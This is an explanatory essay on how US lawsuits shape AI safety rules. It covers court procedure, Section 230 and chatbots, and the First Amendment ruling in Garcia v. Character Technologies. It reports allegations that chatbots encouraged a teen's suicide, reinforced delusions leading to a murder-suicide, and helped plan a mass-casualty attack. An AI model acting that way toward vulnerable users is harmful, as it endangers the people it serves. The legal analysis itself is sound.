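# Early AI Court Cases as Unplanned Safety Governance

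## How courts make rules for AI, and whom they hear

In the United States, judges are answering questions about artificial intelligence that legislatures have mostly left open. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. *AI Regulation Report*, a student study from the University of Florida (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026), reports that lawmakers around the country introduced 1,080 AI bills in 2025 and that most never became law. Meanwhile, authors, bereaved parents, state governments and AI companies have gone to court, where judges decide their disputes under older rules about copyright, negligence, defective products and free speech.

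In each AI case, the judge's job is to settle a dispute between particular parties, but the ruling may also affect how companies test AI systems, what they must disclose about them and whether they can release them. In *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*, an article for the think tank American Enterprise Institute, Jamison and Chelle (2026) call the result a distinctly American form of AI governance. How well it works depends a good deal on court procedure.

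### One lawsuit from start to finish

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can safely take two medicines together. It wrongly answers yes, and she ends up in hospital with kidney damage. She sues the developer in a federal court. Her complaint, the document that opens the case, sets out what happened and the legal wrongs she alleges, such as negligence and a design defect (a flaw in the product's design rather than in how one unit was made). A complaint creates no rule, but other lawyers can copy it. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?*, an essay on the first generative AI suits, Solow-Niederman (2024) found that two law firms representing different authors had sued OpenAI in nearly identical language.

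The company will probably file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case at the start because the woman's allegations, even if true, would not support a legal claim. The judge rules on the motion without deciding whether her account is accurate. If the judge rules that a chatbot is not a "product", her design defect claim ends, and lawyers in the next case will have to frame their claims to avoid the same result. If the judge denies the motion, the case continues, but she has not yet proved her claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let claims of negligence and failure to warn go forward without finding the company negligent.

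Discovery comes next, and each side must hand over relevant documents and data. This stage produces information more than rules, and the information might include internal test results or emails about a known fault. Discovery can take years. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and by May 2026 the court's docket had over 1,300 entries, many of them from disputes over training data and the records of millions of users' conversations (Wilf-Townsend, *Don’t Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*, 2026). Outsiders may see little of this material because judges often issue protective orders that keep it confidential.

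A party that cannot wait for a final ruling may ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops or compels conduct while the case continues. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, won one against the Department of Defense, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Before granting an injunction, a judge has to assess who is likely to win, so the opinion gives an early view of the law but does not settle it.

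Once discovery ends, either side can seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial when nobody disputes the facts that matter. Such a ruling applies the law to evidence instead of allegations, so other companies can learn something fairly specific from it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a public figure sued over false statements in ChatGPT's output. A Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment in 2025, holding that a reader could not reasonably take the output as fact and that the company had been neither negligent nor malicious. The court relied on ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers, which gives other developers a reason to keep theirs.

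If the facts are still in dispute, the woman's case goes to trial. A jury's verdict binds the two sides, but the jury doesn't explain its reasons, so later courts cannot follow the verdict as law. Others can still use it to estimate what a similar claim might be worth. Wilf-Townsend notes that in 2026 juries in California and New Mexico returned major verdicts against Meta and Google over harms from social media, and that these could influence thousands of similar claims.

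The loser can then appeal. A panel of judges reviews whether the trial judge got the law right, and if the panel publishes an opinion, the courts below must follow it in later cases. But as the legal theorist Schauer (2006) points out in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, federal appeals courts commonly decide cases without any opinion.

The parties can also settle at any stage, and a settlement sets no legal rule. The *Garcia* defendants settled in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the Florida judge's reasoning, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026). People still draw lessons from settlements. Jamison and Chelle read *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, a case about hiring software that screened out older applicants, as a clear message that employers remain responsible for their tools. A court may well rule that way, but the case settled without any judge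 doing so.

### How far a ruling reaches

A precedent is an earlier ruling that a court uses to decide a later case. It is binding if a higher court in the same system made it, and otherwise only persuasive. In the federal system, trial courts (called district courts) sit below the courts of appeals, which each cover a region or "circuit", and the Supreme Court sits above them all. A ruling by the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, binds a trial judge in San Francisco but not one in New York. A trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same court. Each state also has its own court system. The woman's claims rest mostly on state law, so her federal judge has to follow the rulings of that state's highest court or, if it has not ruled on the question, predict how it would.

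Trial judges wrote most of the early AI rulings, which therefore bind nobody outside the case but can still persuade other judges. In the autumn of 2023, two judges in the Northern District of California, one hearing *Andersen v. Stability AI* and the other *Kadrey v. Meta*, made similar statements about "substantial similarity", a copyright test that judges invented and that is not in the Copyright Act. Solow-Niederman takes the episode as a sign of how quickly one reading can become established, without calling the statements wrong. Binding precedent is stronger than persuasion. According to Schauer, it has real force only if it constrains a later court that thinks the earlier one made a mistake.

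### Who gets to speak

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The woman with kidney damage has standing. Her neighbour, who uses the same chatbot and worries about it, does not, and neither does a research group that fears the next model will help somebody make a pathogen. Even people with a grievance of their own can fail to show standing. In *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, a suit over an AI coding tool, the judge dismissed the privacy claims because the plaintiffs had not identified which sensitive information was at issue. State courts set their own standing rules, some of which are looser.

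An outsider who cares about the outcome can also become a party by intervening, or file an amicus brief, a non-party's "friend of the court" filing meant to inform or influence the ruling. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*, the committee's chair, Eid (2026), describes a draft federal rule that would reserve intervention on appeal for exceptional cases and generally require intervenors other than governments to have a legal interest "apart from the precedential effect of a decision". Somebody concerned only about the precedent should file an amicus brief instead, and an organisation concerned with AI safety will usually be in that position.

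Permission to file an amicus brief is not hard to get in the federal appeals courts. Under the Fourth Circuit's *Rule 29. Brief of an Amicus Curiae* (2026), the federal government and the states may file without asking anyone. Everyone else needs either the consent of all parties or the court's permission. A request for permission must include the finished brief and explain the filer's interest and why the brief is desirable and relevant. The brief may be up to half as long as a party's main brief. It is due seven days after the main brief of the side it supports, or after the appellant's if it supports neither side. When the losing side asks the court to rehear a case, a private filer needs the court's permission even if all parties consent.

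Trial courts have no national rule on amicus briefs. A would-be amicus files a motion, which the judge has broad discretion to grant or refuse. Some districts have local rules, and many judges borrow the questions in Rule 29, the appellate rule. This matters because the parties build the factual record in the trial court, and an appeals court generally works from that record. An expert group that first appears on appeal can argue about what the evidence means but will struggle to add new evidence.

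Judges also want to know who is behind a brief. An amicus must state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it or a party helped pay for it, and must name outside funders, but it need not name its own members. So a trade association can file a brief without naming the member company that paid for it, provided that company is not a party. The committee had planned to close part of this gap by making organisations name recent members who gave more than $100 towards a brief, but it dropped that clause in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Revised Amicus Disclosure Rule Advanced by Judicial Committee* (2026) reported in June that the supervising committee had unanimously approved the rest of the revised rule.

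### Lawsuits as regulation

Solow-Niederman, who teaches law at George Washington University, thinks courts are already regulating AI in ways that writers on AI governance tend to miss when they treat legislation as setting rules in advance and lawsuits as compensating people afterwards. The essay uses a broad meaning of "regulation" from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, which covers anything that constrains behaviour, whether or not anybody intended it to. Under this definition, a lawsuit regulates both when the judge announces a principle that later judges use and when companies change what they do to avoid being sued.

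Most of the early AI suits were about copyright, and Solow-Niederman argues that judges in these cases do more than apply what Congress wrote, because the statute leaves them a great deal to fill in. Fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission, began as a judge-made doctrine, and when Congress put it into the statute in 1976, the House report said there was no intention to freeze it. Judges still have to work out what its four factors mean for a language model. The argument seems right, though if regulation is defined this broadly, almost any ruling about an industry counts, and whether courts regulate well is a harder question.

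Solow-Niederman sees some benefits in litigation. A real dispute forces a judge to look at particular facts, such as which parts of a book a company copied, instead of guessing about the future of work. Lawsuits also put issues on the public agenda. Karla Ortiz, an artist suing Stability AI, testified before a Senate subcommittee, and the Authors Guild paired its class action with an open letter that thousands of authors signed. Litigation can also bring out information, though in the essay's own example the information only almost came out. When OpenAI tried to move the *Walters* case to federal court, the judge there ordered it to name the members of its limited liability companies. OpenAI withdrew the request and went back to state court, and the names stayed private.

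The worries start with unrepresentative facts. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency's complaint set one of its football photographs beside a machine-made image in which a player's leg bends the wrong way, two players' arms melt together and a smeared Getty watermark floats on top. A judge might recoil from that picture, although ugliness has no bearing on copyright infringement and the watermark belongs to a separate trademark claim. The resulting rule could then cover every image generator. Solow-Niederman had a similar fear about *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about a legal search engine trained on short case summaries: that judges would carry its answer over to chatbots trained on much of the internet. (The trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defense in February 2025.)

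Another concern is who sues, and where. Solow-Niederman looked at fourteen suits filed by October 2023. Many of the plaintiffs were established authors, artists or large companies, and most of the suits were in the Northern District of California. That sample is small and early, and many injury suits have since followed the copyright ones. The locations have changed less. Chelle and Ahmad still found most major cases in California and New York, though they chose the set of well-known cases themselves. A final concern is that courts do not recognise some harms. When millions of people each lose a little privacy, none of them may have a claim, as the *GitHub* plaintiffs found.

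The essay's title alludes to Schauer, and much of its reasoning follows his. Oliver Wendell Holmes had said that great cases, like hard cases, make bad law, and Schauer suggested that ordinary cases do too. A judge making a rule has to imagine the future disputes it will govern, and psychologists have shown that people doing this give too much weight to the example in front of them. The judge also has to decide the current case and will want to decide it fairly, which pulls the rule further towards that case's facts. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael*, the Supreme Court laid down a test for expert witnesses in a case about an expert who blamed the manufacturer for the failure of a bald, badly repaired tyre. Schauer finds it unsurprising that the test was strict.

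Solow-Niederman shares this concern about the quality of decisions and adds a problem specific to AI cases. If a few judges hear a few similar cases, one odd case has more influence. Solow-Niederman therefore proposes more litigation, from more kinds of people in more places, and narrow rulings from the first court to reach each question. Schauer was more doubtful about letting courts make rules at all, but also advised them to decide narrowly until they had seen several examples of a problem.

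Jamison and Chelle are much more comfortable with case-by-case rules. Common law, which judges build up through their decisions, moves in small steps, so it can adapt as the technology changes and avoid locking in premature assumptions about how AI will develop. A detailed statute may be out of date within a few years. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, goes further, arguing that legislation written for a new technology tends to entrench incumbents and that general common-law tools are already adequate. Jamison and Chelle concede that litigation is slow and expensive and leaves businesses with a patchwork of rules.

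The disagreement is over whether courts can undo a bad rule once they have made it, and Schauer has the better argument. Correcting a rule takes a second case, which may not come, because once a rule is clear, the people it disfavors mostly settle or never sue. This does not show that legislatures do better, and Schauer admits that they too overreact to vivid events. He also admits that the court examples may not be typical, but still uses them to support the view that the distortion is frequent. Sherwin (2006), in *Judges as Rulemakers*, finds Schauer's warning about bias persuasive but his overall verdict on the common law perhaps too severe.

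Wilf-Townsend points out that companies keep building while judges wait, which is a problem for anyone who wants courts to go slowly. The 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft add up to more than Argentina's annual output, and a judge will hesitate to rule that the training methods this investment depends on are unlawful. Delay also locks in assumptions that nobody has argued for. It need not favour developers, since a hospital unsure of its liability may avoid a useful tool.

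### Whose safety, and by what route

A safety interest is an interest in AI systems not causing serious harm, and in the means of preventing it, such as testing, disclosure, oversight and the power to restrict or stop deployment. Different kinds of people hold this interest, and court procedure treats them very differently. Some are injured users, like the 14-year-old Florida boy in the *Garcia* case, who died by suicide after heavy use of a chatbot. Others are third parties who may never have used the system, like the murder victim in a suit Axios describes, which alleges that ChatGPT reinforced delusions that led to a murder-suicide.

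The last group with a stake is the public, which faces large-scale risk. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack before the son took his own life. Google responded that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times. The father can sue over the death, but the people such an attack would have killed cannot sue over the danger because they have not been harmed. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, told Axios that suits like these could lead to mandatory pre-release tests for specific harms, though he conceded that this is narrower than the broad testing some people want.

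Courts can affect all of these people unintentionally, most obviously through liability. A developer that might have to pay damages has a reason to add safeguards or hold a product back, even if the claim does not concern safety. Solow-Niederman points out that a copyright ruling might convince a company that the legal risk of building a system is too high, which would stop dangerous and harmless models alike.

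Courts can also govern AI by forcing companies to disclose evidence. Evidence of a skipped test may surface in a suit about something else, if the judge orders the company to produce it and lets the public see it. Companies resist such disclosure. Berkman Klein Center's *When AI Broke Law* (2026) quotes Solow-Niederman's complaint that a leading AI company can scrape data because it is supposedly public, then claim the data is too private to disclose.

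The third way courts make rules for AI is by limiting what legislatures may require. If a court strikes down one state's AI law on constitutional grounds, other states will hesitate to copy it. Disclosure laws are especially vulnerable because a company may challenge a duty to publish information as compelled speech under the First Amendment. A 2026 Utah bill, which the White House tried to block, would have required developers to disclose their safety and child-protection plans. Any state that passes a similar law can expect that challenge. The precedent that decides it may not involve AI. When Eid's committee dropped its plan to make amici name new members who paid for a brief, its report cited *NAACP v. Alabama*, a 1958 decision that let a civil rights group withhold its membership lists from a hostile state.

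## Section 230, from Zeran v. America Online to chatbots

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. The law does not mention AI, but a developer could argue that a chatbot's answers come from other people because the model was trained on their writing. A judge who agreed could dismiss an injured user's claim no matter how careless the developer had been. The strength of that argument depends on how courts have read the statute since 1997, when a federal appeals court first interpreted it in Zeran v. America Online, a case about a prank.

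### Zeran and the duty to act on complaints

In April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted a message on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The message told buyers to call "Ken" at a Seattle number. The number belonged to Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts. He began to get death threats, but couldn't change his number because he ran a business from home. AOL promised to remove the message but refused to post a retraction, and more advertisements went up over the next few days. By the end of the month, Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Then an Oklahoma City radio announcer read the message on air and urged listeners to call.

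Zeran sued AOL for removing the anonymous poster's messages too slowly, refusing to retract them and failing to screen out new ones. He never sued the poster. The trial judge ruled for AOL on the pleadings, without hearing evidence, and the Fourth Circuit upheld that ruling in *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.* (1997).

The appeal depended on an old distinction in defamation law between publishers and distributors. A newspaper is a publisher, and it can be liable for a libel it prints even if nobody has warned it. A bookshop is a distributor. It need not check every book in advance, as Brookings' *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* explains, but it can be liable for selling one it knows to be defamatory. Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors. Zeran therefore argued that once he had phoned AOL to complain, the company had to act, as a distributor would.

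The court chose a much broader reading. It treated distributor liability as one kind of publisher liability, so the statute ruled out both, and it barred lawsuits over a publisher's usual decisions, such as whether to run, change or remove a post. The court reasoned in part that if notice created liability, a service with millions of users would have to investigate every complaint, and its safest response would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critique of the decision, objects that the appeals court went well beyond the trial judge and announced an immunity from "any cause of action" that would make a service liable for a user's information. A case about a defamatory prank hardly required so broad a rule.

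*Zeran* did not bind other federal circuits, but the First Circuit adopted its reading of Section 230 in 2007 and the Ninth Circuit did so in 2009. According to a JD Supra article published more than 25 years after the decision, every federal circuit to consider the holding had accepted it. A California appeals court held that distributor liability had survived Section 230, but the state's highest court reversed that ruling in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006).

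Under Zeran's reading of Section 230, a service that ignored a complaint about a dangerous post would have risked a lawsuit, so it would have needed people to read complaints and decide what to do about them. The court rejected this reading, so services may review complaints but have no duty under the law to do so.

### From users' posts to product design

Because *Zeran* blocked claims over what users post, injured people looked for other grounds to sue. In 2017 three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at over 100 miles an hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, and some users believed the app would reward them for passing 100. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents of the dead sue over the filter's design. The court reasoned that their claim treated Snap as the maker of a product, and that Snap could have made a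 safer one without altering or removing anyone's posts. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley note in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that Georgia's Supreme Court also allowed a claim over the speed filter in 2022.

Recommendation algorithms are harder to classify because they choose among other people's posts. Two federal appeals courts protected them in 2019, according to *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a survey of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a suit by the family of a student who died in the 2015 Paris attacks. The family said YouTube had recommended Islamic State videos. The justices did not decide the Section 230 question because they had just held, in a companion case, that similar claims failed under the anti-terrorism law itself.

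At the *Gonzalez* argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI "generates poetry" and "polemics", which goes beyond picking or analysing content, and that this "is not protected". Henderson and colleagues take the remark as a sign of what Gorsuch believes. It may be, but he immediately added "let's assume that's right" and returned to YouTube, and remarks at oral argument do not bind courts.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit broke with the earlier rulings on recommendations. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's "For You" feed showed her a "Blackout Challenge" video, which encouraged viewers to choke themselves. The trial judge dismissed her mother's suit, citing Section 230. The appeals court revived it, holding that the feed was TikTok's own expression and so was not information from somebody else. Judge Paul Matey, writing separately, would have allowed claims over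 videos that TikTok knew were dangerous, a position similar to Zeran's losing argument. According to Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), three circuits now disagree about recommendations.

Design claims reached a jury in Los Angeles in 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said that becoming addicted to social media as a child had worsened her mental health. Judge Carolyn Kuhl let her case proceed on the grounds that Section 230 protects publishing decisions but not design decisions. According to Hilbert, the ruling counts beauty filters, features that maximise engagement and failures to verify age as design decisions.

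In March the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users. It awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share is $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million, according to Claims Journal (2026). Kuhl refused a new trial in June, and both companies filed appeals in July, as Huamani (2026) reported in *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

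Meta's main objection is that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's videos and not to the platform, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. The objection has some merit, since autoplay can't harm anyone without videos to play. But a company can switch autoplay off without reviewing any videos, so K.G.M.'s claim looks more like *Lemmon* than *Zeran*.

New Mexico has won much larger sums from Meta. In March 2026 a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid held that Meta had created a public nuisance through addictive algorithms and an environment that helped predators find children. He ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, as Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) reports. He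 also ordered changes to the platforms, and Meta said it would appeal. Together the two sums are less than 2 percent of Meta's 2025 profit, which Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) puts at about $60 billion.

In October, a judge issued a far bigger order, requiring Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that the company had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Section 230 is less of an obstacle to deception claims because they concern what a company itself told people. AI developers can face such claims too if they make false statements about safety.

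Section 230 has also become less useful for ending cases early. In August 2026, in the thousands of federal suits over social media addiction, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the law is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued (Axios, *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits*, 2026). A company that loses a Section 230 argument at the start therefore cannot appeal immediately. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that companies can no longer use such appeals to delay discovery. Cope's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls the decision misguided because small services will also have to fight long, expensive cases. Both effects are real, but early discovery, which never happened in *Zeran*, is very important for oversight.

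### Who wrote the chatbot's answer?

The line between content and design is hard to apply to a chatbot because the developer's design choices produce the words. Courts are more likely to ask who wrote the words. Section 230 covers only information from "another information content provider", and it defines a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A website and its user can therefore both be providers of the same text.

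Courts ask whether a service materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful, because hardly any website would have immunity if every bit of help counted as "developing" content. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit denied immunity for questions that made people looking for housing state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, because the site itself had required the allegedly discriminatory answers. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the same court held that Yelp was not the author of a star rating it had calculated from users' reviews.

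If a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a child, and it copies a dangerously wrong answer word for word from a health website, Section 230 probably protects the developer. Henderson and colleagues compare this kind of system to a search engine. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit protected Google's automatic snippets because they came entirely from other people's pages. But an accurate quotation can still mislead. In an example from their article, a model that quoted only existing text answered a question about what to do during a seizure with the "Do Not Do This" part of a medical page. The developer would have trouble blaming the website, which had given the right advice.

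Section 230 protection is less certain when a chatbot summarizes several pages. If one page gave the wrong dose and the chatbot repeated it, the developer could point to the Yelp rating, which also condensed what other people had written. If the chatbot took an adult dose from one page and attached it to a child's age from another, the mistake appears on neither page, and the system itself contributed what made the answer dangerous. A court would have to go through the answer almost sentence by sentence to tell these errors apart. Henderson and colleagues add that citing sources could make things worse, because an invented claim then appears to have an authority behind it.

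The argument for immunity is weakest when the chatbot writes dosage advice without drawing on a retrieved page. Henderson and colleagues discuss Jess Miers's view that Section 230 should still apply, partly because models reproduce some of their training text. Other defenders could argue that a chatbot remixes what people have already written, but Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. If that were enough for immunity, no author would be responsible for anything. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, thinks it does not protect chatbot makers. Judges give little weight to what a law's authors say decades later, but the statute's words "in part" support Cox's view. The developer has a better case if the user typed in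 the wrong dose and the chatbot only repeated it.

Even without Section 230, a developer would be liable only if the parent proved the rest of the claim.

### The nearest ruling

No court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answer. In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring still described the statute's application to new generative AI products as an issue of first impression, meaning one courts have yet to face. The nearest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), concerned advertising.

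The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* lost money to scammers who used Facebook advertisements to get people to buy a Chinese penny stock. They alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used AI to generate some of the advertisements' text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal trial judge in California, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. The tool would not have produced its text without the scammers' input, Seeborg wrote, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers copied material but not newly generated material.

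*Bouck* is weak support for a general rule. It is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and in June Seeborg dismissed the case anyway because federal securities law bars state-law claims of this kind. The plaintiffs had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense by arguing that Meta helped make the false statements, but that argument also turned the suit into a securities case. An appeals court could therefore uphold the dismissal without addressing AI.

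Meta said that software, not a person, had reviewed the advertisement. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not then claim ignorance. On his blog, Goldman calls this reasoning superficial, because companies now leave much of their screening to machines and the law is unsettled on when a machine "knows" something. Still, a developer that relies on one model to oversee another could get the same answer from a court.

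Developers have given judges few chances to rule on whether Section 230 covers chatbots. The law has not played a central role in injury suits against AI companies, according to *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*, an article from the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner. An observer quoted in Fortune (2025) noted that Character.AI had not raised Section 230 and took this as a sign that companies doubt it would work. Character.AI argued instead that its chatbot's output is protected speech.

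### What each rule would encourage developers to build

Henderson and colleagues reject both simple rules. Immunity for everything a model writes would not account for the new content that models produce, and it would give companies less reason to make that content safer. A rule that Section 230 never applies would push companies to invest in safeguards, but no safeguard works every time, so companies would still face some risk of liability. They might respond by making their models refuse to discuss whole subjects, or by not releasing a useful model.

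A rule that looks closely at each system could penalize companies for trying to make their models' output less harmful. A company that passes on horrifying text from other websites word for word might keep its immunity, but if it trained the model to rewrite or avoid such text, it could become an author and lose protection. Hiring people to write better example answers might have the same effect, since the company would then be supplying content itself. These results would conflict with Section 230's purpose, because Congress wrote it partly to stop courts from punishing services that tried to moderate. A system that sticks closely to particular sources has a stronger claim to immunity but a weaker claim to fair use under copyright law.

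Losing Section 230 immunity by adding safety training is a serious worry for search tools that mostly quote. It matters much less for ordinary chatbots, which already write new text and so have little immunity to lose. Safety work could still hurt a chatbot company by creating records that it knew about a danger, but in a negligence case the same work helps show reasonable care.

Henderson and colleagues propose removing the penalty for trying to reduce false speech by protecting companies that follow good practices, which might include correcting a persistent error after someone reports it. They acknowledge that people could abuse such a system to suppress true statements, and that a chatbot often has nothing to take down because it writes each answer afresh. But the proposal would revive much of the duty that Zeran wanted to impose on AOL and apply it to AI developers.

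## Garcia v. Character Technologies: speech or product?

When a Florida mother sued over her son's suicide, Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230. It argued that its chatbots' words were speech and that its users had a right to receive them. If the court had fully accepted that argument, the case would have ended before discovery. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida declined to accept it at that stage and let the mother treat the app as a product with a defective design (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, 2025).

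### The allegations

The mother's complaint, which no court ever tested, alleges that Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He allegedly became addicted within a couple of months, and he withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app attributed his troubles to social media. He died in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

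His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed the case for her, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. Her claims included negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defect even if nobody proves it was careless. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), objects that strict liability assumes courts can weigh all of a technology's effects, and that it could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm.

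Garcia also sued Google and the founders of Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The two had developed a language model called LaMDA as engineers at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left in 2021 to start the company. Google later supplied Character Technologies with computing power, and in 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

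### Why the company could speak for its users

People can usually assert only their own constitutional rights in court. Conway allowed an exception, relying on cases such as *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which a beer seller challenged an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. The Supreme Court let the seller assert the young men's rights because the law barred it from selling them the beer. Garcia wanted to restrict the distribution of Character.AI, so Conway let the company assert its users' rights.

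The company had a practical reason to rely on its users' right to receive speech. If it had claimed the chatbots' words as its own expression, it would have had a harder time denying responsibility for them.

But a right to receive speech only helps if what is received is speech. The company compared its chatbots to video games characters and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected. Conway replied that the company had to explain how its chatbots were like them. The Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 because they communicate ideas through devices such as plot and dialogue. Conway wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (a large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots).

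She therefore wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech. This is narrower than holding that it is not speech, and the company could have raised the defense again once there was evidence. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* called the decision a "punt". The trade group NetChoice overstated the decision by describing it as a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output.

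### Justice Barrett's question

Conway took her main guidance from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms moderate posts. The majority said that a platform expresses something when it selects other people's posts and combines them into a feed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but wrote separately about algorithms. She reasoned that if a platform's staff write an algorithm to remove posts supporting a view they dislike, the algorithm carries out their choice, and the First Amendment protects that choice. She was less sure about an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also considered owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a language model to decide what that means. She left open whether a human being with First Amendment rights would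 have chosen to exclude anything in that case.

Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's AI example. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, attacked this reasoning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). FIRE pointed out that Barrett wrote only for herself, discussed facts that were not in the case, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" be different. That is all true, but her doubts matter more than FIRE allows. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that she was one of five justices who joined the majority opinion in full, so without her, parts of it would have lacked a majority.

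A better objection is that the comparison is inexact. Barrett asked whether a platform had made an expressive choice, but Character Technologies asserted its users' right to read, which may not depend on whether the company made any choice.

Her question has already come up in other cases. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Jose treated blocking posts as protected expression but recommending them as unprotected, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly criticizes the ruling.

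### Can there be speech if nobody meant it?

Garcia argued that words count as speech only when a person intends to communicate something with them. As the National Constitution Center recounts, she cited a case in which an appeals court refused to hear a free speech claim on behalf of Blackie, a talking cat, because Blackie was not a person. Conway cited the same case in a footnote about chatbots. FIRE replied that the rights at stake belong to developers and users, and that nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot.

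A law clinic at the University of Colorado filed an amicus brief supporting Garcia on behalf of three youth organisations: Encode, Design It For Us and Young People's Alliance. According to Grigic's *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, the clinic argued that a language model produces text by applying statistical methods to its training data, without human intent. Copyright law does not protect material that no human created, and the clinic wanted the First Amendment to follow the same rule. The comparison is weak because copyright exists to reward authors, while free speech law also protects readers.

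In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argued that a lot of human choice goes into a chatbot, because people select the training data, grade the model's draft answers and write rules about what it should refuse to discuss. They did not think developers needed perfect control over a chatbot to express themselves through it. Joseph Weizenbaum chose the rules for his early chatbot ELIZA but could not have known everything it would say, because its replies often quoted the user. Users express themselves through chatbots too, for instance when they ask for a polite email telling a neighbour to turn the music down.

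This argument is most convincing when a developer has decided what a chatbot should say about a subject, but much less so when the chatbot writes a sentence that nobody at the company chose, in a private role-play with a teenager.

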